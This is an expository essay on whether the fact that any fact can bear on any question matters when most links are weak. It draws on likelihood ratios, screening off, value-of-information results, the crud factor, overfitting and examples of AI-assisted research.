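# Does it matter that any fact can bear on any question, if most of the links are weak?

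## How a fact bears on a question and how strongly

A fact bears on a question, or is relevant to it, when learning the fact changes how probable some answer is. The size of the change depends on background knowledge, meaning everything the reasoner already knows or assumes. With enough background knowledge, almost any fact can shift the probability of almost any claim, which is called the thesis of universal relevance.

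People who accept that any fact can bear on any question disagree about whether this makes a practical difference. Some think it doesn't, because nearly all of the links are too weak for anyone to notice, let alone use, and people are right to keep ignoring most facts when they think about most questions. Others think a capable enough reasoner doesn't need a strong clue, because it can combine a very large number of weak ones into a firm conclusion. The disagreement matters for rules on dangerous information, because people who restrict a topic assume that facts outside it add little to the danger.

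When ice cream sales rise in a seaside town, so do drownings, though ice cream doesn't cause them. Briggs points out in *Class 50* that the sales figure is still relevant to a forecast of drownings, and that a forecast can be good without getting the causes right. The figure is relevant because the reasoner already knows that hot weather both sells ice cream and sends people into the sea. Without that knowledge, the figure is nearly useless. It is also nearly useless once the reasoner has the temperature, because the temperature screens off sales from drownings, meaning that sales add nothing further to the forecast.

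### Relevance as a change in probability

The usual definition comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who published it in 1921. Bowles (1990), in *Propositional Relevance*, calls it the received one. A proposition p is relevant to a proposition q, on background evidence h, if

P(q | h and p) ≠ P(q | h)

where the vertical bar means "given". If the two probabilities are equal, p is irrelevant to q on h. Relevance so defined holds among three things, and Fazio and Mascella (2023), in *Some Remarks on the Logic of Probabilistic Relevance*, build a formal logic for it on that footing. Asking whether p is relevant to q, with no h in view, is like asking whether a town is far away without saying from where.

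Relevance is symmetric under this definition, so if ice-cream sales are relevant to drownings, drownings are equally relevant to ice-cream sales. Gardenfors (1991), in *Belief Revision and Relevance*, doubts that this fits ordinary intuition, because a mother's blond hair seems relevant to her daughter's, while the reverse seems odd, since the daughter's hair did not cause the mother's. But doctors reason from effect to cause when they diagnose a disease from its symptoms, so the symmetry looks like a strength. If a fact is relevant to a claim, its absence is too. A week of poor ice-cream sales, for example, should lower the forecast of drownings.

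Bowles's more serious complaint is that relevance then depends on the order of learning. Suppose two propositions would each, alone, make a conclusion certain. Whichever one the reasoner learns first is relevant, and the other is irrelevant because it changes nothing. Bowles proposes to drop the background and call p relevant to q if, considering only those two propositions, the probability of q given p is anything other than one half. That may suit the grading of arguments in a logic class, where a premise still supports its conclusion after someone has heard a better one. It does not suit the present dispute well, because the dispute is about what one more fact would add for someone who already knows a good deal, and without that background, ice-cream sales have no connection to drownings.

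### Likelihood ratios and bits

A yes-or-no definition of evidence doesn't distinguish a clear fingerprint from a vague rumor. The likelihood ratio does, by dividing the probability of the fact if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, given the same background knowledge. A ratio of 1 means the fact is no evidence at all. *What is Evidence?* by Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine that beeps at winning and losing lottery numbers alike.

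The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 2/3 corresponds to odds of 2. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence equals the final log-odds, a rule the statistician I. J. Good states in *Weight of Evidence*. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and adding one bit doubles the odds.

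According to Good, the change in probability doesn't reliably measure the strength of evidence, because equal changes can require very different amounts of it. A move from 1/2 to 3/4 takes about 1.6 bits of evidence. A move from 3/4 to 1 is the same size, but no finite amount of evidence can produce it.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives an example in which either Andrew or Betty is coming to collect you from the airport, and you think the two equally likely. You see a blue car, which Andrew is twice as likely to be driving (one bit against Betty). It honks, which Betty is four times as likely to do (two bits for her), and it was there before you, which is twice as likely with Betty (one more bit for her). The total is two bits in favor of Betty, which is odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Simply adding the weights requires the three observations to be independent once you know who is driving.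 Where they overlap, the second observation gets only the weight it still has after the first. The total is the same in either order, which answers most of Bowles's complaint, because the order of learning changes only how much credit each fact gets.

Alan Turing used these sums for codebreaking in 1941, with a unit he named the ban and divided into tenths, or decibans. Good, who worked on the same problem, considers a deciban about the smallest weight that human judgment can perceive. A deciban corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 5 to 4, or a third of a bit.

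A much weaker clue might appear 51% of the time if a claim is true and 49% of the time if it is false. Its likelihood ratio is 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04, which is 0.058 bits of evidence. That is about a sixth of the smallest amount Good thinks a person can perceive.

| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Weight in bits | Moves a 50% probability to | Moves a probability of 1 in 1,000 to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
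| The 51/49 clue, when it appears | 1.04 | 0.058 | 51% | 1.04 in 1,000 |
| One deciban | 1.25 | 0.32 | 56% | 1.25 in 1,000 |
| One bit | 2 | 1 | 67% | 2 in 1,000 |
| A strong clue | 100 | 6.6 | 99% | 91 in 1,000 |

Even 0.058 bits overstates what someone can expect to gain by looking for the clue. When the claim is true, the clue still fails to appear 49% of the time, and its absence then counts against the claim by the same 0.058 bits. The average is

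0.51 × log₂(0.51/0.49) + 0.49 × log₂(0.49/0.51) = 0.02 × log₂(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.0012 bits.

A link is weak when, as here, the fact supplies only a small fraction of a bit. The average information supplied shrinks faster than the gap between the clue's two percentages. A clue that appears 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% if it is false has ten times the gap of this one but supplies a hundred times as much information, 0.117 bits on average. Still, the weaker clue's average is above zero. Good credits Turing with the general result that the expected weight of evidence in favor of the truth is never negative, and is zero only when no possible observation has any weight. Whether many such clues add up to anything depends on how much they repeat one another.

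The strong clue in the table has a likelihood ratio of 100, or 6.6 bits, more than a hundred times the weight of the 51/49 clue when each appears. It raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 99%, but from 1 in 1,000 to only about 9%, so a strong clue can leave a claim improbable. A strong clue may also be rare. If the clue appears in half of the cases where the claim is true and in one in 200 of the cases where the claim is false, looking for it yields an average of 2.8 bits when the claim is true. If it appears in one in a hundred true cases and one in ten thousand false cases, the average drops to about 0.05 bits, because the search nearly always finds nothing.

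### What "any fact can bear on any question" means

Weights can also cancel. Krämer (2016), in *A hyperintensional criterion of irrelevance*, discusses a case from the philosopher Ken Gemes. Someone throws two dice, and the claim is that the first came up odd and the second even, which has a probability of 1/4. The evidence is that the first die shows a 1 and the second shows a 1, 3, 5 or 6. The first part of the evidence raises the claim's probability to 1/2, a weight of 1.6 bits in its favor, and the second part lowers it back to 1/4, a weight of 1.6 bits against it. By the usual definition, the evidence as a whole is therefore irrelevant, although nobody investigating the dice would discard it.

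Keynes saw the difficulty and preferred a stricter test, on which a fact is irrelevant only if nothing that follows from it changes the probability. But the stricter test counts far too much as relevant. Gardenfors sets out a result of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap that, under this test, every statement that logic alone does not settle is relevant to every other such statement.

An example with a coin and the weather shows how this happens. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads, and the chance of rain tomorrow is 20% whatever the coin does. "Heads" implies "heads or rain", and given only that weaker statement, the chance of rain is 33%. So something that follows from "heads" raises the probability of rain, which makes the coin relevant to the weather by the stricter test. But the test leaves out that "heads" also implies "heads or no rain", which alone would lower the chance of rain to 11%,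 and that the two statements together return it to 20%. Krämer avoids this result by denying that "heads or rain" is part of the content of "heads", which seems right. Universal relevance obtained this way is an artifact of logic and doesn't help a forecaster.

The thesis worth discussing is that, for any fact and any claim still in doubt, there is some background knowledge given which the fact changes the claim's probability. In argument, people switch between this thesis and two stronger ones, so it helps to consider them separately.

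It is hard to deny that any fact could bear on any question, given the right background knowledge. Suppose two friends agree that one of them will hang a red towel on her balcony if the answer to a question is yes, and leave it indoors otherwise. For anyone who knows of the agreement, the towel settles the question, whatever it is, and any other fact could serve as the signal instead. The best-known philosophical statement of this idea is Jerry Fodor's "isotropy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* reports it as the view that anything could be relevant to confirming a scientific theory.

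The claim that a particular reasoner's current knowledge connects the two facts goes further. It is often true, because two probabilities are seldom exactly equal unless something makes them equal, as a fair coin or screening off does. A reasoner can also have the knowledge without drawing the inference. In the encyclopedia's example, a novice chess player has all the information needed to foresee the consequences of a move but often fails to foresee them. A better reasoner with the same knowledge would find connections that the novice misses.

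The strongest claim is that the connection is strong enough to matter. Both sides can accept that some knowledge would link ice-cream sales to nearly anything, and even that an ordinary person's knowledge links them to a great deal. They disagree about whether links that provide a thousandth of a bit of information are ever worth anyone's attention.

Philosophical definitions of evidence do not settle how much weight is enough. *Evidence and counterexample to positive relevance* gives two that Peter Achinstein considers in *The Book of Evidence*. Under the first, a fact is evidence for a claim if it raises the claim's probability at all, so the 51/49 clue counts, as does any weaker clue that raises it. Under the second, the claim's probability given the fact must exceed some threshold, such as one half. This ignores how much the fact changed the probability. The sun will probably rise tomorrow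 given today's ice-cream sales, so the sales would count as evidence for the sunrise even though they have nothing to do with it. A usable threshold would have to apply to the weight, and its level would depend on what is at stake and what other clues the reasoner can add.

### Why no fact has a strength of its own

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a fact is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false, given what else is known. The strength of the evidence can therefore change with either the claim or the background knowledge. A week's ice-cream sales are almost no evidence about that week's drownings for a lifeguard with a thermometer, but somewhat stronger evidence for someone abroad with no weather report. For a third person, who knows that the town's kiosks sell most on days when a jellyfish warning keeps people out of the sea, high sales are evidence of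 fewer drownings. For all three, the sales are strong evidence about how much tax the ice-cream company will pay.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with the example of a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The robot can now fill the cup, which matters if its job is to make tea, and the shelf under the cup is now bare, which matters if its job is to clean the cupboard.

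The number of bits a fact gives depends on what the reader already knows, so nobody can label each fact in a library with a fixed number. A bus timetable gives most people no information about where a certain courier will be at nine o'clock. It may give several bits to someone who already knows that the courier always takes the first bus after eight.

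## The case that universal relevance makes no practical difference

Four arguments support ignoring most facts, even though the right background knowledge could connect something like ice-cream sales to almost anything. First, most links are too weak to detect. Second, most of the distantly related facts only repeat what closely related facts already show. Third, most small clues don't change any decision. Fourth, looking for clues takes time and can make a forecast worse. All four are more persuasive when the reasoner is one person with limited time than when thousands of clues can be gathered with little effort.

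### Most links are too weak to detect

*Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (Yudkowsky, 2008) estimates that the pull of a penny on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ meters per second squared. Even if it acted in one direction for a year, that pull would shift the Moon by less than the width of a proton. The Moon's position does depend on the penny, but nobody could tell from looking at the Moon whether the penny had landed heads or tails, because quantum uncertainty and thermal noise are far larger than the effect. Every event depends physically on its whole past, but people could notice only a small fraction of those connections.

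Very weak links are impractical to use even in large numbers. Raising a claim from 1 in 1,000 to even odds takes about ten bits of evidence. Clues as weak as the 51/49 one would supply that, on average, after about 8,600 independent observations. With percentages of 50.0000001 and 49.9999999, it would take nearly 10¹⁸ observations.

A question can also have only a limited number of strong links. Statisticians often measure a link between two quantities by their correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line forecast from the other accounts for. *The piranha problem* (2021) proves that many variables cannot all correlate strongly with an outcome unless they also correlate with one another. In the simplest case, where the variables don't correlate with one another, the squares of their correlations with the outcome add up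 to at most 1. So no more than four of them can have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and no more than 100 can have a correlation of 0.1. If thousands of separate facts bear on a question, nearly all of them must bear on it weakly.

But the same limit allows 10,000 such variables to each have a correlation of 0.01 with the outcome, and together they would determine it completely. Links too weak to notice individually can therefore still be useful in combination.

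Yudkowsky doesn't offer the penny as a reason to ignore weak connections, either. His essay is about lying, and he argues that people very commonly underestimate how connected facts are. Someone who falsely tells a geologist that a pebble came from the beach at Half Moon Bay may be caught at once, because it is the wrong kind of rock or not worn enough, and a liar who isn't a geologist can't know which details to worry about. Courts have convicted rapists years after the crime on evidence the rapists didn't know they could leave. Observers can therefore notice more connections as their knowledge and instruments improve.

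There are limits to what a single object can reveal. Yudkowsky doubts that a pebble could reveal the Earth's continents or politics, though it would seem to reveal the laws of physics. A reader commenting on the essay objected that even this goes too far, since electrical forces hold a pebble together and much the same pebble could exist under a very different law of gravity. Weakness seems a good enough reason for any observer to dismiss the penny, but not the pebble, and a great many facts are more like the pebble.

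### Distant facts add little once nearer ones are known

Fire screens off heat from smoke, meaning that once we know whether there is a fire, smoke is no further evidence of heat. Temperature screens off ice-cream sales from drownings in the same way. The example comes from *Continuous Integration and Software Quality* (2023), a software engineering paper.

Suppose the chance of a fire is 10%. Heat occurs in 90% of fires and 10% of the time without one, while smoke occurs in 80% of fires and 5% of the time without one. Before any evidence, the chance of smoke is 12.5%, and feeling heat raises it to 42.5%. But for someone who already knows whether there is a fire, feeling heat doesn't change the chance of smoke, which is 80% if there is a fire and 5% if there isn't.

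If, in most of the world, distant facts bear on a question only through a few nearer ones that are easier to check, people lose little by ignoring the distant ones. *Everything Is Correlated*, an anthology of writings on weak correlations, suggests that human traits work roughly this way. A few central variables account for much of the variation, and almost all the others add a little each, mostly through the central ones. That would help explain why researchers have struggled, even with very large data sets on people's lives, to beat forecasts from a few core variables.

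John Wentworth, who studies how minds form abstractions, extended the point to long chains in 2021 with a result he named the Telephone Theorem, after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Call the original message M₀ and the later ones M₁, M₂ and so on, where each player hears only the player before. No player can pass on more information about M₀ than they received, so the amount falls or stays level at every step, and since it can't go below zero it must eventually settle. Wentworth showed that whatever survives in the long run is some feature of the message that the players pass on almost perfectly. In symbols, there are functions f such that

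fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, and the later messages bear on M₀ only through those functions. In the game, the surviving feature might be the length of the message, while the words themselves end up scrambled. In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon make the earlier position of any one molecule useless for prediction, but the energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same. Someone forecasting the state of the gas tomorrow needs those few numbers and can forget the rest.

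This is perhaps the most attractive of the four arguments, because it explains why ignoring most facts works so well. But a nearer fact screens off the others completely only when the reasoner knows it for certain. Suppose that, instead of seeing the fire, someone hears about it from a neighbor who reports 90% of fires and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none. The report alone raises the chance of smoke to 42.5%. If the person then feels heat as well, the chance rises to 72.5%, so the heat still adds a good deal of information. Most of the central variables in social data are also known only imperfectly. *Everything Is Correlated* points out that researchers measure things like intelligence and home environment with so much error that they can rarely control for them fully, so the lesser variables still add information.

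The Telephone Theorem also describes the limit of very many steps and doesn't give the number of steps after which a particular fact becomes useless. Distance doesn't predict that number. Starlight crosses light-years of space almost unaltered, and a photograph can then preserve it for a century. People can also repair a chain by asking the speaker to repeat the message.

The information that survives may also be spread across many places. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, throws the original away, cuts two copies of each copy, and so on. Each cut adds a random error with a standard deviation of, say, one millimeter. After ten rounds there are 1,024 strings, and a single string typically differs from the original by about 3.2 millimeters, while their average differs by only about one millimeter. With more rounds, a single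 string becomes useless as a record of the original, but the average of all of them stays about as good as before, so it would be wrong to judge the whole pile by one string.

### A clue that changes no decision is worth nothing

Suppose a market trader must decide whether to take a stall tomorrow. She will make $100 if the day is dry and lose $100 if it is wet, so she should take the stall only if she thinks a dry day is more likely than not. She puts the chance of a dry day at 30%. A neighbor offers her a clue that will move her estimate to either 29% or 31%, with equal probability. Even at 31% she would expect to lose $38 by going, so she will stay at home either way. The clue is therefore worth nothing to her, even though it is relevant and would improve her estimate.

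De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove the general rule that information is worth zero exactly when every choice that is best now is certain to remain best afterward. In one of their examples, a safe option pays 2 whatever happens. A person can instead bet against an event, which pays 3 if it doesn't happen and nothing if it does, or bet on it, which pays 2.5 if it happens and nothing if it doesn't. The safe option is best whenever the event's probability is between 1/3 and 4/5. Someone who starts at 1/2 therefore gains nothing from the large amount of evidence that can't move the probability outside that range.

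The result is different when a small change in someone's estimate would change their decision. If the trader had started at 50%, a clue that moved her estimate to 49% or 51% would have been worth $1, because half the time she would go to market, with an expected gain of $2. Few people are exactly at the threshold, but a published clue reaches many people. Imagine a million traders whose estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a clue that moves any estimate near 50% by one point up or down. About 98% of the traders would have no use for the clue, but it would be worth about $10,000 in total to the rest.

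Some decisions also have no threshold. A forecaster who must name a probability and is penalized by the square of the error gains something from any clue that moves the forecast. A clue that will move the forecast from 30% to either 29% or 31% cuts the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.2099. De Lara and Gossner show that when the best choice shifts smoothly with belief, as it does here, the value of information grows roughly with the square of how far beliefs move, so a tiny clue has a very small but positive value.

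The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a broader result in 1984. If V(θ) is the payoff a person can expect with an amount θ of information, then under certain conditions V′(0) = 0, so the first small amount of information is worth almost nothing in proportion to its size. If information has a fixed price per unit, nobody should buy just a little of it.

*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the conditions for this result. The probabilities of the various signals must change smoothly as θ rises from zero. The person's best choice must be the same for every signal when θ is zero, and must change continuously as θ rises. A tie between two options can break this second condition, because the slightest hint then makes the choice jump. A rare signal that settles the question can also break it. Chade and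 Schlee extend the result well beyond the simple cases that Radner and Stiglitz considered, but they call their conditions strong.

Even where the result holds, it is a poor reason to dismiss many pieces of weak evidence together. If the curve starts flat and information is ever useful, the curve must later get steeper, so over some range each extra amount of information is worth more than the one before. Suppose the trader can collect many clues as strong as her neighbor's, all independent of one another given whether the day will be dry. She would need at least 18 clues, all favorable, to raise her estimate from 30% to above 50%, so any smaller collection is worthless.

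| Independent clues | Value to the trader |
|---|---|
| 1 to 17 | $0 |
| 100 | about $0.30 |
| 1,000 | about $11 |
| 10,000 | about $29 |
| A perfect forecast | $30 |

Increasing the number of clues from 100 to 1,000 multiplies their combined value by more than thirty, but anyone who tested the clues one at a time would have discarded all 1,000.

Whether a small amount of information is worthless also depends on what kind it is. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount by how far it moves beliefs on average, and shows that if people can choose the most useful information of a given amount, even the first small amount has value in proportion to its size. For instance, the neighbor's clue is worth nothing to the trader, but a 1-in-2,600 chance of a perfect forecast, which removes about as much uncertainty on average (in bits),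 is worth about a cent. If an adversary chooses the information instead, the first small amount is worthless from almost any starting belief.

Someone who can get only a little information should usually look for a fact that might settle the matter, even if they probably won't find one. A few faint clues aren't worth getting, so the trader should refuse her neighbor's offer unless she has hundreds more like it.

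### Searching costs effort, and weak cues can mislead

The trader gains about $11 from 1,000 clues, but she has to buy or find them first. At a cent each they cost $10, which leaves her less than a dollar ahead, and at two cents each she loses about $9. If she has to check them herself at a minute apiece, she works for nearly 17 hours to gain the $11. For most people and most questions this is probably reason enough to ignore weak links, but it depends on the price of clues, which can change. With software that could find and check clues at a hundredth of a cent each, she would pay a dollar for 10,000 clues worth $29.

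A more serious difficulty is that the trader is assumed to know exactly how strong each clue is. She would have to estimate the strengths from past days, and some patterns in any set of past days are accidents. Statisticians call it overfitting when a forecasting rule absorbs these accidents along with the real patterns, and it makes the rule do worse on new cases.

The harm is easy to estimate for ordinary linear regression, the standard method of fitting a weighted sum of cues to past cases. Each extra cue adds an error of roughly 1/n of the unexplained variation, where n is the number of past cases. If the cue is independent of the others, it removes a share of the variation equal to the square of its correlation with the outcome. A cue with a correlation of 0.01 therefore starts to help only at about 10,000 past cases. A thousand such cues could together account for 10% of the variation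 in an outcome. But with weights estimated from 5,000 cases, they would add more than twice as much error as they removed, and the forecast would be better without them. With 100,000 cases, they would improve it substantially. Methods that shrink uncertain weights toward zero reduce the damage, so overfitting is an argument against using weak cues carelessly or with too little data.

The psychologist Paul Meehl used the term "crud factor" for the tendency of everything in psychological data to correlate at least a little with everything else. In 1991 Lionel Standing and two colleagues tested the idea on 135 variables measured in 2,058 people. On average, a variable had a statistically significant correlation with 41% of the others, compared with the roughly 5% that chance alone would produce at the usual 5% level. With that many people, though, a correlation of only 0.043 counts as significant,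 even though it accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation.

Sampling error alone does not explain these correlations. *Everything Is Correlated* reports a simulation of 1,000 cases of 1,000 unrelated variables, in which only 0.2% of the pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.1. Real data contain such correlations even where they make no sense. Ferguson and Heene (2021), in *Providing a Lower-Bound Estimate for Psychology's "Crud Factor"*, picked out 15 nonsense variables in one large sample from aggression research and 14 in another, and found some correlations near or above 0.10. They advise researchers not to take effects below 0.10 as support for a hypothesis.

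A bigger sample doesn't help much in telling a causal effect from background correlations. According to *The Crud Factor*, an online explainer with an interactive model, if background correlations are typically about 0.1, then beyond roughly 100 cases, extra data mostly gives a more precise estimate of the background. When a causal effect is only as large as the background, a researcher who knows only the exact correlation will still be wrong 31% of the time about whether the effect is there. A better design, such as assigning people to groups at random, can separate the two.

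This is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to know what causes what than for someone who only wants a forecast. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, Meehl (1990) criticizes tests of explanatory theories and says that most of his criticism doesn't apply to practical predictions, such as predicting suicide risk from a certain response to the Rorschach inkblot test. A forecaster can use a correlation without knowing what produces it, as with ice cream and drownings. The crud factor is some of the best evidence that weak links are everywhere, at least in data about people, but it doesn't show how much information each link adds to the others. If most of them run through the same few central variables, they may add very little.

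Researchers also use the term loosely. Orben and Lakens (2020), in *Crud (Re)Defined*, reviewed its history and found widespread confusion about what the crud factor is and whether anyone can estimate it. They complain that this makes it easy for psychologists to use the crud factor to disregard results they don't want. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, for example, reports 198 correlations between mental tasks, with a median of 0.13, and compares them to a crud factor under which anything from 0 to 0.20 is just noise, though it also cites Orben and Lakens's criticism. That cutoff is twice Ferguson and Heene's 0.10, and a correlation of 0.20 accounts for four times as much variation. "Noise" is also the wrong word, because noise averages out as a sample grows and these correlations remain.

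## The case that capable reasoners can use weak links in bulk

People who think weak links matter can accept most of the opposing case. A single 51/49 clue is useless to the market trader, and someone who followed up every such clue would never get to market. But they make four claims about a reasoner who knows more than the trader, thinks more quickly and easily, and can run tests. Small weights of evidence add up. Background knowledge turns many weak links into strong ones. Faster, easier thinking makes more links worth following. And a reasoner who can choose what to observe next isn't limited to the weak clues it already has.

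### What a geologist can read from a pebble

Ten thousand facts that each raise the odds of a claim by a tenth of a percent will together multiply the odds by about 22,000, if they don't repeat one another and all point the same way. Any one of them alone would raise a probability of 50% only to 50.025%. But links as weak as a penny's gravitational pull on the Moon add up to very little even in bulk, so the argument depends on how many links are stronger than that.

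The strength of a link depends partly on who is looking at the fact. Suppose a geologist and a layman each examine a gray pebble that came either from Half Moon Bay or from another beach up the coast. If 60% of the pebbles on the first beach are gray and 50% on the second, the layman gets a likelihood ratio of 1.2, or about a quarter of a bit. The geologist recognizes a kind of rock that makes up 20% of the pebbles on the first beach and 1% on the second, and so gets a ratio of 20, or 4.3 bits.

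Background knowledge can also weaken a link, as a label naming the beach would here. So a reasoner who knows more will find more strong links only on questions its knowledge hasn't already answered, which are usually the ones people want help with.

### Free evidence never lowers expected value

In 1967 Good proved a theorem that seems to favor using all the evidence you have. Suppose someone draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down. The chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13, or 23%. Then you notice a mark on the back, and you know that only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings, which makes the chance 20%. Both figures are correct given the evidence behind them, and the puzzle behind the theorem is why you should prefer the second. The example comes from the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson, who gave an answer close to Good's in 1931, as Torsell (2024)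 describes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

Good's answer is that people who use the extra evidence can expect to do at least as well as people who don't. Call the available acts A₁, A₂ and so on, and the possible results of an observation E₁, E₂ and so on. Someone who chooses at once must pick one act to cover every result, while someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result. If U(Aⱼ | Eₖ) is the payoff to expect from an act given a result, then

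Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ U(Aⱼ | Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) U(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

where the left side is the expected payoff from looking first and the right side is the expected payoff from choosing at once. For each result, the best act pays at least as much as the act chosen blind, so the average over all results is at least as high too. The two sides are equal only when a single act is best whatever the result, which is why the neighbor's clue was worth nothing to the trader.

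Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with an even-money bet of $1 on a horse called Red Rum. Suppose you give Red Rum a 40% chance of winning. The bet would lose 20 cents on average, so you don't make it. A tipster then offers you a free forecast, and you think he is equally likely to predict a win or a loss. You also think Red Rum wins 60% of the time when the tipster predicts a win and 20% when he predicts a loss. If you listen, you will bet only when he predicts a win. Those bets gain 20 cents on average, so the tip is worth 10 cents. You can still lose a dollar by following it, because the theorem covers only what you can expect beforehand.

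The most important condition is that the evidence must be free. Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities as costs. Good also applied the theorem to evidence a person already has, by treating a look through one's own records as another observation, and Torsell quotes him as saying that this holds "provided that the cost is negligible." The cost is seldom negligible for a human being. Most people could look up last week's ice-cream sales in a minute but might need days to work out everything the figure implies. Good's ideal reasoner draws all those inferences at no cost, so the theorem doesn't oblige anyone else to think about every fact.

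Looking at the evidence must also not change the payoffs. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of someone who prefers a crime novel to a biography and can find out who the villain is before choosing. The information is free and relevant, but it spoils the novel. Schwarz also describes a psychologist who works out which of two boxes you would pick unprompted and puts a dollar in that one. A friend slips you a note with a 90% reliable tip about which box has the dollar. You get the dollar if you ignore the note, but if you read it, you will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. (This assumes causal decision theory, on which people judge an act by what it would bring about.) *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that in contests between rivals, an action can change how likely the possible situations are, and extra information can then lower a person's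 expected payoff.

A stranger exception involves an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. Ahmed and Salow suppose that a glance narrows the direction only to three neighboring positions, such as 52, 53 and 54 when the hand is at 53. The person looking can pay 60 cents to bet that the number is odd or that it is even, and a winning bet pays $1. Before looking, she would expect to lose 10 cents on either bet, so she declines both. After looking, she bets on even when the number is odd, and on odd when it is even, because two of the three remaining positions are the true position's neighbors. She therefore loses 60 cents. The example works only if she can't tell exactly what the glance has taught her, since otherwise she could infer that the hand is at the middle position. Philosophers dispute whether someone can be unable to tell this, but many faint impressions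 seem to be like that.

Free information can also harm a cautious reasoner. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers someone who holds a range of probabilities instead of a single number and judges each option by its worst case in that range. The information can make her worse off if she has to act on it, but not if she can ignore it.

### When thinking is cheap

Good's theorem doesn't give the size of the gain, so the cost of following a link still matters. Suppose an archive holds a million documents, and one in 100,000 contains something worth $1,000 to a historian. On average, each document is worth a cent to her. If reading a document costs her a dollar, she will spend a million dollars reading the whole archive to find $10,000 worth of material. If software can read each document for a tenth of a cent, she will spend $1,000 to find the same material.

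In late 2026, the historian Mark Humphries asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra who had drawn an unsigned 1808 sketchbook, now at Yale. The pictures follow a common route from Montreal to Fort William, so the route alone didn't identify the artist. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the model named a French aristocrat, Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, and located a travel journal of his. Inc. Russia reports that the model took 22 minutes and that one of the key finds was a footnote in a 2014 dissertation on refugees from the French Revolution. Humphries ordered the documents himself and found a diary entry describing the sketchbook's drawing of Fort St. Joseph.

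Few historians of Canada would read a dissertation on French refugees on the chance that a footnote identified an artist. But the footnote, once found, led to strong evidence. So the case supports the claim that faster thinking makes more links worth following, though it gives less support to the claim that thousands of faint hints add up. Faster thinking also doesn't prevent overfitting, because a faster forecaster has no more past cases to learn from than a slower one.

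A reasoner who can choose its observations has a further advantage. Suppose one of 1,024 boxes contains a ring. Opening the boxes one at a time takes about 512 tries on average to find it. Repeatedly asking whether the ring is in a particular half of the remaining boxes takes exactly ten questions, because each answer supplies a full bit. At the average rate of the 51/49 clue, ten bits took thousands of observations.

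Chosen experiments still take time to run. Google DeepMind and the Polish startup Molecule.one recently used AI to develop a way of making carbon–carbon bonds by removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule. Inc. Russia reports that the system planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and an automated laboratory ran them. Most of the reactions did not give the intended result. Chemists found that some starting materials were incompatible and helped the AI adjust the conditions, and the team ended up with 52 compounds. The project took 31 days, and the 30 minutes of planning made up less than a thousandth of that time.

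The reasoner's greatest advantage is probably that it can choose what to observe, but this changes the argument, because a chemist who has to run an experiment has not worked out the answer from the weak links already available.

### General relativity from a falling apple

*That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Yudkowsky, contains the boldest version of the case for weak links. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker, about one every second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer, and people read the flickers as a string of bits. The second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only seven places, and the message approximately repeats after 16,384 bits. From this, scientists work out that it is a kind of picture, 512 cells wide. The message ends after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits.

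The scientists have ten years to study the picture before another arrives. By the third picture they have worked out much of the physics of an alien universe with five dimensions of space, and their descendants eventually outwit the aliens who sent the pictures. They show some brilliant newcomers only the first 32 rows of a picture and test the newcomers' theories on the other 224, which protects well against overfitting.

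Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame. Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time, might not be the leading hypothesis at that point, but it would be "under direct consideration."

The argument is that a reasoner could generate candidate laws of physics without having seen much of the world, and use data only to choose among them. The laws of physics are short enough to write down, and mathematicians often invent the mathematics before anyone has a use for it. Bernhard Riemann, for instance, worked out the geometry of curved spaces well before Einstein needed it. In theory, very little data is enough to choose the right law. A single bit can be expected to eliminate at most half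 of the remaining probability, but a thousand ideal bits could pick out one theory from about 10³⁰¹ equally likely ones, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits.

Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a formal method that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives simpler ones a higher starting probability, and updates them all on the evidence. No real machine can carry it out. He uses it to show that people who say there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from limited data tend to assume, without reason, that humans come close to it.

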